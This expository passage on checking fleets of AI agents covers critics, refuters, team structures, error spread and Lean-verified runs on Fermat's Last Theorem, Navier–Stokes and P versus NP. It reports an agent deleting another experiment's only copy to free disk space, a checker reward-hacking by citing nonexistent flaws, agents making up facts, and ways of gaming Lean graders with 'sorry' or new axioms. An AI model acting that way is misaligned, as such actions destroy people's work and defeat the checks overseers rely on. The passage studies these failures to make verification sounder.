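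Labeling an answer as a model's own work can change how the model rates it, but may not change whether the model corrects it. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that models rated the same text 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt named them as the author than when it named another model. But in a related test, all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. The errors were probably too easy for that test to reveal a difference.

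### Critics of code

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) compared ways of adding critics to a coding agent on 105 programming-contest tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. The agent alone solved 77% of the tasks. Having it criticise its own work or adding one separate reviewer did not change that share. With two separate reviewers, it solved 75%.

One research team tested its own method, which adds a critic to code review. A coder writes a program, a reviewer looks for bugs, and the critic checks the review for false objections and missed bugs. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds while the program stays fixed. The coder then revises it, and the process repeats. The system accepts the program when the reviewer and critic immediately agree that it has no flaws. This method solved 87% of the tasks, compared with 82% for a system with five agents.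 The difference is only about five tasks, so some of it could be luck.

The same method did worse than a single reviewer on 100 real code changes. Qiu and Gill compared its comments with those of human reviewers using F1, which penalises both missed and unmatched comments. The method scored 0.457, and the single reviewer scored 0.495. In one case, the reviewer approved the code and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this *false consensus*, because the two agents agreed without enough evidence.

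They then changed the burden of proof. The critic had to agree, cite code that contradicted the reviewer, or raise a concern without such code. If that concern was about a suspected bug, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed the bug or ruled it out. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods compared. They wrote the new rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other code. Matching human comments is also an imperfect measure, since a reviewer can find a real bug that no human mentioned.

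A weak reviewer that can change the code can do more harm than good. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) reports a test in which the coding agent Codex reviewed work by Claude. The pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8% because the review fixed three failures but broke 13 correct solutions. Those figures imply about 116 tasks, of which Claude had failed ten without review. With so few failures to fix, even a modest false-alarm rate lowered the pass rate.

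Running a test can settle a dispute that further argument would not. In Agarwal's search for defects, ten reviewers unanimously but wrongly agreed that a security flaw existed. Another agent then compiled the software and ran three test cases, which showed that it didn't. After that, Agarwal required practical evidence before reporting a software defect. Tests can also mislead. One test program in the same project detected the result of its own calculation instead of a fault in the software it was supposed to test.

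The refuters also made the opposite mistake, unanimously rejecting a real defect that survived only because a person overruled them. Over 31 days, the process rejected about 79% of some 171 candidates. Nobody measured how many of the rejected ones were real, so the rejection rate doesn't show how accurate the refuters were. One person ran the project and changed the procedure along the way, so we also can't tell which part of it helped most.

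### Revising until the objections stop

When a refuter objects, the worker usually revises its answer, and the revision may remove the objection without fixing the fault. This can happen even if the worker doesn't intend it, because a system that stops at the first version without objections will accept some versions whose errors the refuter cannot detect.

Suppose workers submit 100 drafts. Fifty are right, 40 contain an error that the refuter catches, and ten contain an error that it misses. The refuter raises no false alarms. Without revision, the system accepts 60 drafts, of which 50 (83%) are right. If the workers instead revise the 40 rejected drafts until the refuter has no objection, suppose half become right and half end up with an error that it misses. The system then accepts all 100 answers, of which 70 (70%) are right.

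Revision has raised the number of right answers from 50 to 70 but lowered precision from 83% to 70%. The refuter accepted 20% of the wrong answers among the original drafts, but it accepts all of those among the final versions because revision has removed the errors it could recognise. A team that measures its refuter on first drafts will therefore overestimate how well the refuter catches wrong final answers. A better test is to have a sample of final answers reviewed by experts, or by a checker whose objections the workers never saw.

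Qiu and Gill describe a case where an objection made correct work worse. Claude, working alone, fixed a software issue with a 24-line change that passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Under their method, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, although the issue did not require this. The critic did not dismiss the question, the coder made extra changes to address it, and the final version failed the tests. Over all 500 issues in the benchmark, the method still solved 75.2%, compared with 71.6% for the agent alone, but used about 4.5 times as much computing.

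Revision may be more useful when the checker has specific requirements. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a planning agent wrote checks for each part of a task before the work began. If a part failed any check, it went back to the worker, which could try up to three times before the planner made a new plan. This system got 41.2% of olympiad mathematics problems right, compared with 29.0% for a similar system whose verifier had only the general instruction for each part. Both systems were scored against the benchmark's own answers, not the planner's checks.

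*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used the most checks. Its proof-writing system began with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times. In each round, the model revised the best proofs in response to objections, stopping when one proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on a leading competition for undergraduates.

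Passing 64 checks requires a very low false-alarm rate. If each check had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a correct proof would pass all 64 less than 4% of the time. Shao and colleagues had found that, during training, the checker could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. They therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the objections were real, and used its verdicts to improve the first. The average quality score of the objections rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first checker's proof scores remained as accurate as before.

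The experts' grades are good evidence that the final proofs were mostly right. The 64 approvals are weaker evidence, because the same model wrote the proofs and did all the checks, so its errors were probably correlated. On an open research problem, experts might need months to grade the result.

### The size of the experiments

| Experiment | Material | Agents or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, debate | short questions | two debaters and a judge |
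| Qiu and Gill | contest programs, code changes and software issues | one to five agents |
| Huang and colleagues | competition proofs | up to seven checks per proof in the version above |
| Jain and colleagues | comments on student programs | 14 judges |
| Shao and colleagues | competition proofs | 64 checks per proof |
| Agarwal | defects in software and standards | ten reviewers on one claim, more than 80 agents in one campaign |

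Most of these tasks were short. Qiu and Gill estimated that each method would need more than 300 hours for the 500 software issues, or roughly 40 minutes per issue. Agarwal's project lasted a month, but it consisted of many separate candidates, and a person directed the work. The proof system made thousands of checks, but these were separate calls to one model, not a hundred agents working together on a problem over hours or days. Larger fleets have used refuters, including the red-team desk of the P versus NP project, but none of these experiments compared checking rules at that size.

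## Controlled experiments on agent teams and long tasks

When a fleet of 1,000 agents proves a theorem, nobody repeats the project with ten agents to see whether they could have proved it too. Controlled experiments can answer such questions by giving the same tasks to agents organised in different ways. The tasks have known answers, so the experimenters can tell when an agent or a checker is wrong. But most of these experiments are small, using teams of three or four agents, a single agent, or ten separate attempts at a task.

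### Five ways to organise agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested nine models from three companies on six benchmarks, which covered web research, financial analysis, crafting in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Only eight models were available for the last two, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent arrangement.

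| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7 |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 11 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate in rounds | 47.7% | 26 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator gives work to three agents and checks what they return | 46.3% | 28 |
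| Hybrid | As centralised, but the workers also message one another | 45.2% | 44 |

Every arrangement had the same instructions and tools, and a similar reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per task. Each team split this budget among its members, so the experiment tests whether several agents do better than one agent that thinks for longer.

The budgets were probably not equal in every respect. Hybrid teams solved almost as many tasks as single agents but only a fifth as many per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used more tokens, which makes their failure to beat single agents more striking. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that studies of agent teams hold different quantities constant, and that results favouring teams seldom come from comparisons with equal compute.

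Teams did about as well as single agents on average across all the benchmarks, but results varied widely by task. Centralised teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent teams lowered the success rate in Minecraft crafting from 56.8% to 17.0%.

A financial question is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, then used much of its budget on messages about a job that one agent could finish in three turns.

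### Two measures of error amplification

According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They define this measure as the extra work that coordination failures cause, and both figures are *trace-level* estimates derived from the tokens in each run's logs. The first figure therefore does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

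The *task-level* measure is simpler:

error amplification = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks a single agent fails

The paper puts this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates in the table give slightly lower ratios, 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. A ratio of 17 would be impossible because single agents failed 53% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9.

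The trace-level score is also hard to interpret. Teams of independent agents have the highest score, even though the agents never communicate and Kim and colleagues counted no coordination failures among them. The researchers attribute this score to individual mistakes that reach the final output because no agent checks them. But when their analysis accounted for other features of the teams, the trace-level score had no significant effect on success.

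There is better evidence that checking helps. When an orchestrator or other agents reviewed a team's work, the rate of factual errors was on average 22.7% lower than for single agents. The reduction was 31.4% in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to check. Independent teams had a 4.6% higher error rate than single agents. None of these figures measures the precision of accepted results, because no checker in the experiment could reject a team's final answer.

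### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. On software repair, for example, the weak model GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the tasks alone and 25% to 35% in teams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% alone and 55% to 70% in teams. The 45% rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line tasks.

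Each of those scores came from only 20 tasks, so it could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low. Luck would then produce part of the pattern, because a single agent with a lucky score will tend to look better than the teams, and one with an unlucky score will tend to look worse.

The statistical support for the ceiling is weaker than the paper suggests. The analysis tested whether extra agents help less when the single agent is stronger. The effect was significant at first (p = 0.004), but not after the researchers allowed for similarities between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105). They cite another result that stayed significant after this correction, but it mainly shows that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do well.

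The full statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in success rates among combinations that the researchers had held back, or 41% with a different measure of the language models' ability. A simpler model that used only general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The full model picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the held-back combinations. However, when the researchers applied it to three newer language models, it predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three, but they were not the best for any of them.

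Even if the ceiling is real, it doesn't count against using a fleet on the opening problem, where a single agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts. But a team may not help even when single agents have a low success rate. On the command-line tasks, single agents solved about 34% and centralised teams solved only 28%.

### From nine agents to a hundred

Most of the teams had three workers, or four agents counting the orchestrator. For two models, Kim and colleagues also tried teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five.

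They also fitted a curve to the number of turns that a team of n agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

From this they conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four agents. Extending the curve to 100 agents gives about 7,700 turns, which would leave less than one token per turn if the team still had 4,800 tokens to share. But a real fleet's budget usually grows with the number of agents, and most of its agents never speak to one another. In the textbook project that Gloeckle and colleagues describe, workers saw each other's work mainly after it had been merged.

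Other designs keep improving beyond nine agents. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents publish short messages in a shared store that the others could search. A search returns only a few messages, however many agents are writing, and ranks them partly by how often later messages cite them. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, going from one agent to 16 raised the share of theorems proved in Lean from 24% to 56%, and the share of web research questions answered correctly from 38% to 65%. On software repair, the gains stopped at eight agents. The researchers report that the method continues to scale to 128 agents.

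These teams used more computing as they grew, so the results are compatible with a limit under a fixed computing budget. They also suggest that performance depends heavily on how much each agent has to read. In one test, agents looked for contradictions planted in software manuals. Teams whose members read everything the others wrote found at most 7% of the contradictions, whereas 16 agents with the searchable store found 29%.

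The contradiction test measured whether the team found the planted errors, but it did not penalise false reports, so it does not show whether the team's reports can be trusted. Ranking messages by citations could also help a shared error spread, because a false result that many agents build on would rise in the search results. Nobody has shown that this happens in the system, but a test that counts only successes would be unlikely to reveal it.

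Errors may also spread in a large team when they would die out in a small one. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models mistakes passing between agents much as epidemiologists model a disease. In each round, an agent adopts a neighbour's error with probability β and corrects its own error with probability δ. An error spreads at first if

βρ > δ

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. If every agent reads every other, ρ is one less than the number of agents. Suppose β is 1% and δ is 30%. With ten agents, βρ is 9%, so errors die out. With 100 agents it is 99%, so they spread, although each agent responds to each message exactly as before. Real agents would probably not read 99 colleagues' messages as closely as nine, so these numbers are only an illustration. They do show why a safe result with ten agents may not hold for a hundred.

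One way to predict how a larger system will behave is to measure how individual agents respond to errors and combine the measurements. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) reports that this method identifies which systems spread errors more strongly than others. The method would still have to be tested on a real fleet before anyone could rely on it to estimate an error rate.

None of these experiments tests merging many workers' results. A software task ends with one repair to one project, and a finance task with one answer. In a fleet, hundreds of accepted changes may end up in the same shared copy, and the chain formula showed that even a small error rate per change can make the whole copy unreliable. The results for three to 16 agents are therefore very weak evidence of how reliable that shared copy would be.

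### Errors within a long run

Experiments with single agents can at least show how errors develop over many steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* collected 2,518 runs by agents doing software repair, command-line computer use and biological data analysis. The software and computer-use runs averaged about 30 steps, and some runs had as many as 200. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. They also checked whether every step was correct in the software and computer-use runs.

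In software repair, as an earlier section described, agents were far more likely to take a wrong step after another wrong step. The same was true in computer use, where 5.3% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 58.1% were wrong after a wrong one. Overall, a step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong.

That ratio could arise even if errors never caused further errors, because some runs are harder than others. Suppose 45% of steps are wrong in the hardest 10% of runs and 1% are wrong in the rest. If no mistake led to another, a step would still be wrong about 38% of the time after a wrong step and 3.6% of the time after a correct one. To look for causes, the researchers had language models read the runs and classify each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. New mistakes made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run but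 only 39% in the last third. This suggests that errors do cause others, though two judging models agreed only moderately on the classification.

Coding agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers think the difference comes from feedback. Coding agents can learn from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing test that the repair worked. Computer-use agents had less of this feedback, so noticing a problem seldom led to a confirmed fix. The researchers consider the contrast provisional because the samples were small.

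When no error message appeared, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was correct in itself, so a checker that examined only that step would have found no error. For a fleet, these results suggest that the checks available during the work may matter as much as the worker's ability to spot its own errors.

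Even when they read the whole run, models usually failed to locate the first mistake. The best of six leading models identified the exact step in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. The models did better when they only had to decide whether a run had failed, but their errors differed widely. On software, the reported scores imply that GPT-5.5 accepted 18% of failed runs and rejected 55% of correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 68% of failed runs and rejected 17% of correct ones.

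The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on the labelled runs. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on command-line tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose instead, the rates were 84.3% and 75.8%. A checker trained on examples of natural failures may therefore do better than a larger general model, at least on tasks similar to its training data. On biological data analysis, which was not in Scout's training data, the success rate rose by only about three percentage points.

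An agent can also cause damage while producing a correct result. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark still counted the task as solved. In a fleet whose workers share files, this could destroy other workers' results, and a checker that saw only the finished answer would miss it.

### Where a team's errors begin

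Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed team runs to find where errors entered. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and its visible result usually appeared much later. In 88 of the runs, human annotators had already marked the step they considered decisive. In 37 of these, the error had entered earlier, usually because the plan or the team's list of facts already contained a false assumption. In ten of the 95 runs, the managing agent had given its team a garbled or different version of the task, so the agents never worked on the real question.

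An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the team responded in 34, typically by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the original error. For example, a team might notice that it was stuck in a loop and choose a different action, but keep the false belief that had caused the loop. Again, the sample excludes any runs that a full repair saved.

The researchers also judged which safeguards could have detected each error and reached the part of the system that contained it. The same safeguard could count for several runs.

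| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the workers ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when work stalls | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

Recording sources was the most direct remedy more often than any other measure, mainly because it would have exposed facts that agents had made up. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

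Wang and colleagues did not run the teams again with the safeguards, so these percentages are not success rates. An independent judge with access to the evidence can still miss the error, as the six models did when they searched long runs for the first mistake. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, and it suggests giving checkers the original task and the raw evidence as well as the workers' summary.

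### Choosing among ten attempts

Zhang and colleagues built VeriHarness, a checking system for tasks such as writing reports and completing spreadsheets, where no program can check the whole result. An agent attempts each task ten times. A second agent, running on the same model, receives all ten results and the source files, but not the correct answer or the marking scheme. It can search the files, run code and recalculate figures.

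Three copies of the model check the ten attempts. The first looks for points on which the attempts differ and consults the sources to settle them. The second looks at the points on which all ten agree and tries to prove them wrong. The third reads both sets of findings and chooses the best attempt, which it can also revise to correct errors the first two found.

Agreement between attempts was a poor guide to correctness. In a sample of professional tasks in banking, law and consulting, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same answer in all ten attempts on 917 points, and 34% of those answers were wrong. The attempts disagreed on another 775 points. At least one attempt was right on 74% of these, but the most common answer was right on only 47%, so a majority vote would discard many correct answers.

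Zhang and colleagues compared VeriHarness with other ways of choosing, using two models and five benchmarks. The table gives the average score out of 100.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| An average attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| One judge scores all ten attempts | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament between pairs of attempts | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Pairs compared on separate criteria | 49.5 | 51.2 |
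| Agent with the same files and tools, but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Perfect choice | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |

VeriHarness picked better attempts than every alternative on all five benchmarks with both models. Access to the files explains only part of the improvement, since an agent with the same access but no set procedure gained about half as much. VeriHarness still achieved less than a third of the gain possible from always picking the best attempt. On most tasks where one attempt was much better than the average, a better checker could still add more than VeriHarness did.

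The gains came almost entirely from tasks on which the attempts disagreed. On the professional tasks, choosing with VeriHarness raised the score by 6.1 points when the attempts differed and by 0.6 when they agreed. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because choosing cannot help when all ten answers are the same. Revising the answer can still help, but only if the checker finds the shared error. In about 70% of the shared errors that the checker examined but missed, it had tested a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

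After studying tasks it had got wrong, the model wrote new checking instructions. Scores on separate professional tasks were 6.8 points higher with these instructions than with ones people had written. One lesson the model recorded was that a recalculation does not confirm other attempts just because it matches them. This is a sensible rule for any fleet whose workers and checkers share a model.

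VeriHarness always delivers a result, though it lists the points it could not settle. The scores therefore measure the quality of those results and do not include a false acceptance rate. Anyone who needs to know when to discard all ten attempts would have to test that separately.

### When almost every attempt fails

The VeriHarness experiments used about 26,000 attempts, which cost more than $100,000, or about $4 each. The attempts outnumbered the workers in even the largest fleets, but they were spread over about 1,300 tasks and two models, and no checker had to choose among more than ten attempts.

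Ten attempts are enough to study selection when an average attempt earns about half the available marks. If each attempt had a 1% chance of solving the problem, all ten would usually fail, and the checker would have to reject every one.

The experimenters would need about 300 attempts at each problem for a 95% chance that at least one is right. At $4 an attempt, 100 such problems would cost about $120,000 before any checking, and attempts at harder problems would probably cost more.

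## Large fleets whose results a proof assistant checked

AI companies have run fleets of agents on problems where almost every attempt fails. Several of the largest runs were in mathematics, where the proof assistant Lean can check whether a proof is complete even if thousands of agents wrote it and nobody has read it.

| Run | Agents | Time | When Lean checked the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | dozens | 11 days | each proof on submission, then the whole |
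| Euler equations, September 2026 | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | not reported |
| Navier–Stokes equations, September 2026 | about 10,000 | 88 hours | afterwards, over 17 hours |
| Fermat's Last Theorem again, November 2026 | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | each proof on submission |
| P versus NP, November 2026 | 117 | unsolved after about 20 hours | each lemma on submission |

The first Fermat run was too small to count as a fleet, but the second one built on it.

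### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many other agents approved it.

Lean lets the word "sorry" stand in for a missing proof while work is in progress, and the rest of the project still compiles. A worker could also assume the result as a new axiom, or swap the theorem for an easier one. A fleet therefore needs a grader that checks for these problems as well as whether the proof compiles. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that accepts a proof only if it compiles, proves exactly the posted statement, and contains no "sorry" and no new axioms.

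An agent can also submit a disproof, a proof that the statement is false. In one project on the platform, an agent built its argument on a lemma that a second agent disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition to the lemma, and the corrected version completed that branch of the proof.

None of these checks shows that a statement means what people think it means. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, had agents translate a textbook into Lean. One theorem in the book covers matrices of every size, but the agents proved it only for sizes one to seven, as seven separate theorems. All seven proofs are valid, but they don't establish the result for larger matrices. Elsewhere, the agents left out part of a definition or added a condition that wasn't in the book.

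A statement can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 17" is true because there are no such primes. If an agent accidentally writes conditions that nothing can satisfy, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

Definitions can go wrong in the same way. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a rule for proving that something holds for every x by proving it for an arbitrary x. The textbook puts two conditions on the rule, one of which ensures that x is arbitrary, but the first Lean version left out both. Without them, someone who had assumed that x is even could conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted this version because the definition was well-formed, even though it defined the wrong rule.

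### Checking the statement

Mistranslations can be common. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) checked a small model's Lean proofs by hand and found that only about 43% were faithful to the original mathematics (*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*). Large fleets use much stronger models, so their translations are probably more faithful.

Reviewers also miss some mistranslations. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a two-stage review missed about one in six errors that people had confirmed. Most of the human auditors had themselves accepted at least three unfaithful translations. The test used textbook statements, and research-level statements may be harder to judge.

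People may not have to check very much, because a Lean theorem's meaning depends on its own statement and the definitions it uses, not on the thousands of lemmas in its proof. If an agent proposes a false lemma, nobody will be able to prove it, and a true but useless lemma only wastes effort. On the Prove2Me platform, people check the main goal, its definitions and some milestones before the work begins, and leave the other lemmas to the agents.

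Reading Lean takes training, so the platform has a separate agent translate each of these statements back into ordinary mathematics. The agent doesn't see the original, so it can't fill in anything the Lean version left out. A person then compares the translation with the original.

Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check in this way. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and its Lean statement takes one line. The Navier–Stokes statement is harder to get right because it has to express what it means for a fluid's motion to be smooth, to have finite energy and to break down. In a textbook project, every statement needs checking because readers may use any of the theorems.

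### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that its agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory whose researchers helped build Prove2Me. About 7% of the lines in the final proof, not counting boilerplate, came from these attempts.

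The effort succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, which keeps a graph linking each theorem to the smaller theorems its proof uses. Agents could search the graph for pieces that still needed a proof and were ready to work on. They followed a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's proof, so they knew the overall route worked. The hard part was writing out every step for a computer, which took 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean.

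During the run, Lean checked the proofs and agents reviewed the statements, but the reviews sometimes missed errors. On the last morning, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had argued one case instead of computing it. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample before any agent had tried to write a proof. About an hour and a half before the run ended, another agent objected to a different lemma that a reviewer had approved. The reviewer had cancelled a function from both sides of an equation, although that function can send different inputs to the same output. Cancelling squares fails for the same reason, since 2² = (−2)² but 2 ≠ −2. Without the objection, agents could have spent hours on an unprovable lemma.

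Late corrections did not always take long. On the ninth day, agents found that a statement was false, corrected it and finished the whole branch containing it in less than three hours.

People wrote the one-line goal and occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a theorem by Barry Mazur. The agents decided which smaller statements to prove and how to prove them. They also estimated how long each part would take, often badly. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes. One agent estimated a few days for a lemma whose proof depended on a theorem expected to take months.

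At about 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, the platform marked the theorem as proved. However, it had compiled each proof separately, assuming the statements that the proof relied on. If lemma A relied on lemma B and lemma B relied on lemma A, both proofs would compile, but neither lemma would have been proved.

To close the loophole, Anthropic reports, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single Lean project. The build confirmed that the final theorem rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. A tool from another organisation checked that the statement was the intended one and replayed the proof through the kernel. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers in a different language, also accepted every part of the proof, so the result is very unlikely to depend on a bug in Lean.

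The names of the intermediate results can still mislead. The proof includes only the special cases it needed of famous theorems by Mazur, Kenneth Ribet and others, and the project's documentation includes a warning not to cite them as the general theorems. This doesn't weaken the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but anyone who reused one of these results because of its name could assume it was more general than it is.

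### Euler and Navier–Stokes

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on every open Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that there were six, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, and quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any".

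OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. One was about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. The question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. Nearly 100 agents proved that it can. OpenAI's researchers then decided that the related Navier–Stokes problem, which includes viscosity, was the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler proof.

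People therefore made more of the strategic decisions than in the Fermat run. They chose the problems and asked different groups of agents to prove or disprove different versions of them. They encouraged the groups to try varied approaches, used the coding agent Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas, and passed them to other groups. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run. Within each group, the agents presumably decided which arguments to develop and which to trust.

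After the agents found a Navier–Stokes proof, another model, GPT-6 Astra, translated it into Lean and verified it. The agents could run code during the first 88 hours, so they may have checked some steps by computer, but OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how the agents checked one another's arguments.

The translation took only 17 hours, which suggests the argument was already close to complete. Readers can infer much less from that time about the arguments the fleet had already abandoned, or about how long the agents had believed them.

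A late check was enough for the final result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the 166-page proof, which they could hardly have worked through by then.

People still had to read the theorem's statement carefully. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and OpenAI proved the two in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that most people discussing "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the versions without a force. A headline that says only that the equations can break down therefore overstates the theorem. Gusev and Bernal Neira also note that an independent review has to check whether the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim.

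### Fermat again, with 1,000 agents

In November 2026, Martin reported that 1,000 agents had produced a new Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. They did receive a good deal of help:

- 60 statements to prove, consisting of the final theorem and 59 milestones, each with a one-line description
- the definitions that those statements used
- 47 lemmas that the earlier run had already proved
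- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the theorem
- a division into one lead and 999 helpers, with instructions for the lead to split up the work
- 19 automatic reminders to the lead of how much time remained

The definitions were probably among the most valuable items. Gloeckle and colleagues observe that people often consider definitions the hardest part of a formalization to write, and that more of the project depends on them than on anything else. The milestones also helped, because they followed a route that mathematicians already knew led to the theorem. If an agent failed to prove one, it could reasonably look for a better proof, whereas on an open problem the milestone itself might be false.

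Agents could compile their work at any time in their own copy of the project, and a grader checked every proof they submitted to the shared copy. Other software monitored the agents throughout for unsafe actions, not mathematical mistakes. The agents decided how to break the milestones into smaller lemmas and which agents should prove them.

The run was about nine times as fast as the first one, used a third as many output tokens and produced a proof one-seventh as long. Fleet size may not explain these differences, because the agents also had a newer model, different software and the first run's lemmas. A comparison with 100 agents under the same conditions would help separate these possible causes. The team's own 100-agent runs can't serve as that comparison, because their overloaded machine interrupted more than half of them.

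### P versus NP in public

The P versus NP problem is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The design-tool company Brilliant has been running a fleet on it in public since 22 November 2026. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes the project as it stood after about 20 hours.

Thirty senior agents direct 87 others in six programs, each with its own approach. "Thinker" agents first argue about a step informally. If it holds up, "builder" agents write it in Lean. The grader compiles each proof, checks it again with the kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly the recorded statement from the three standard axioms. The grader applies the same rules to proofs from outside the fleet. By the second morning, 38 outside contributors had proved 48 steps.

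Two groups of agents work across all the programs. The red team looks for counterexamples, and the project gives a refutation the same standing as a proof. The barrier desk checks whether an approach belongs to one of three large families of techniques that mathematicians have proved cannot settle P versus NP.

An agent makes the barrier desk's decisions, and Lean doesn't check them. If the desk wrongly lets an approach through, the fleet may waste time on it, but Lean still won't accept a false proof. If the desk wrongly rules an approach out, the fleet may abandon the only route that works, and no later step would automatically reveal the mistake because there would be no proof for Lean to check.

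Agents also judge which routes are promising and whether a formal statement matches its plain-language description. One agent writes the project's public news and another reviews it. The site had already published two corrections, one to fix an overstated phrase.

The 457 lemmas are true as stated, but they were small results, some of which mathematicians already knew. One shows that a certain kind of wire in a smallest possible circuit can feed at most two gates. A fleet could prove thousands more lemmas like this without getting closer to the answer. None of the six programs had yet reached a major milestone that Lean had checked.

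### How often were the agents wrong?

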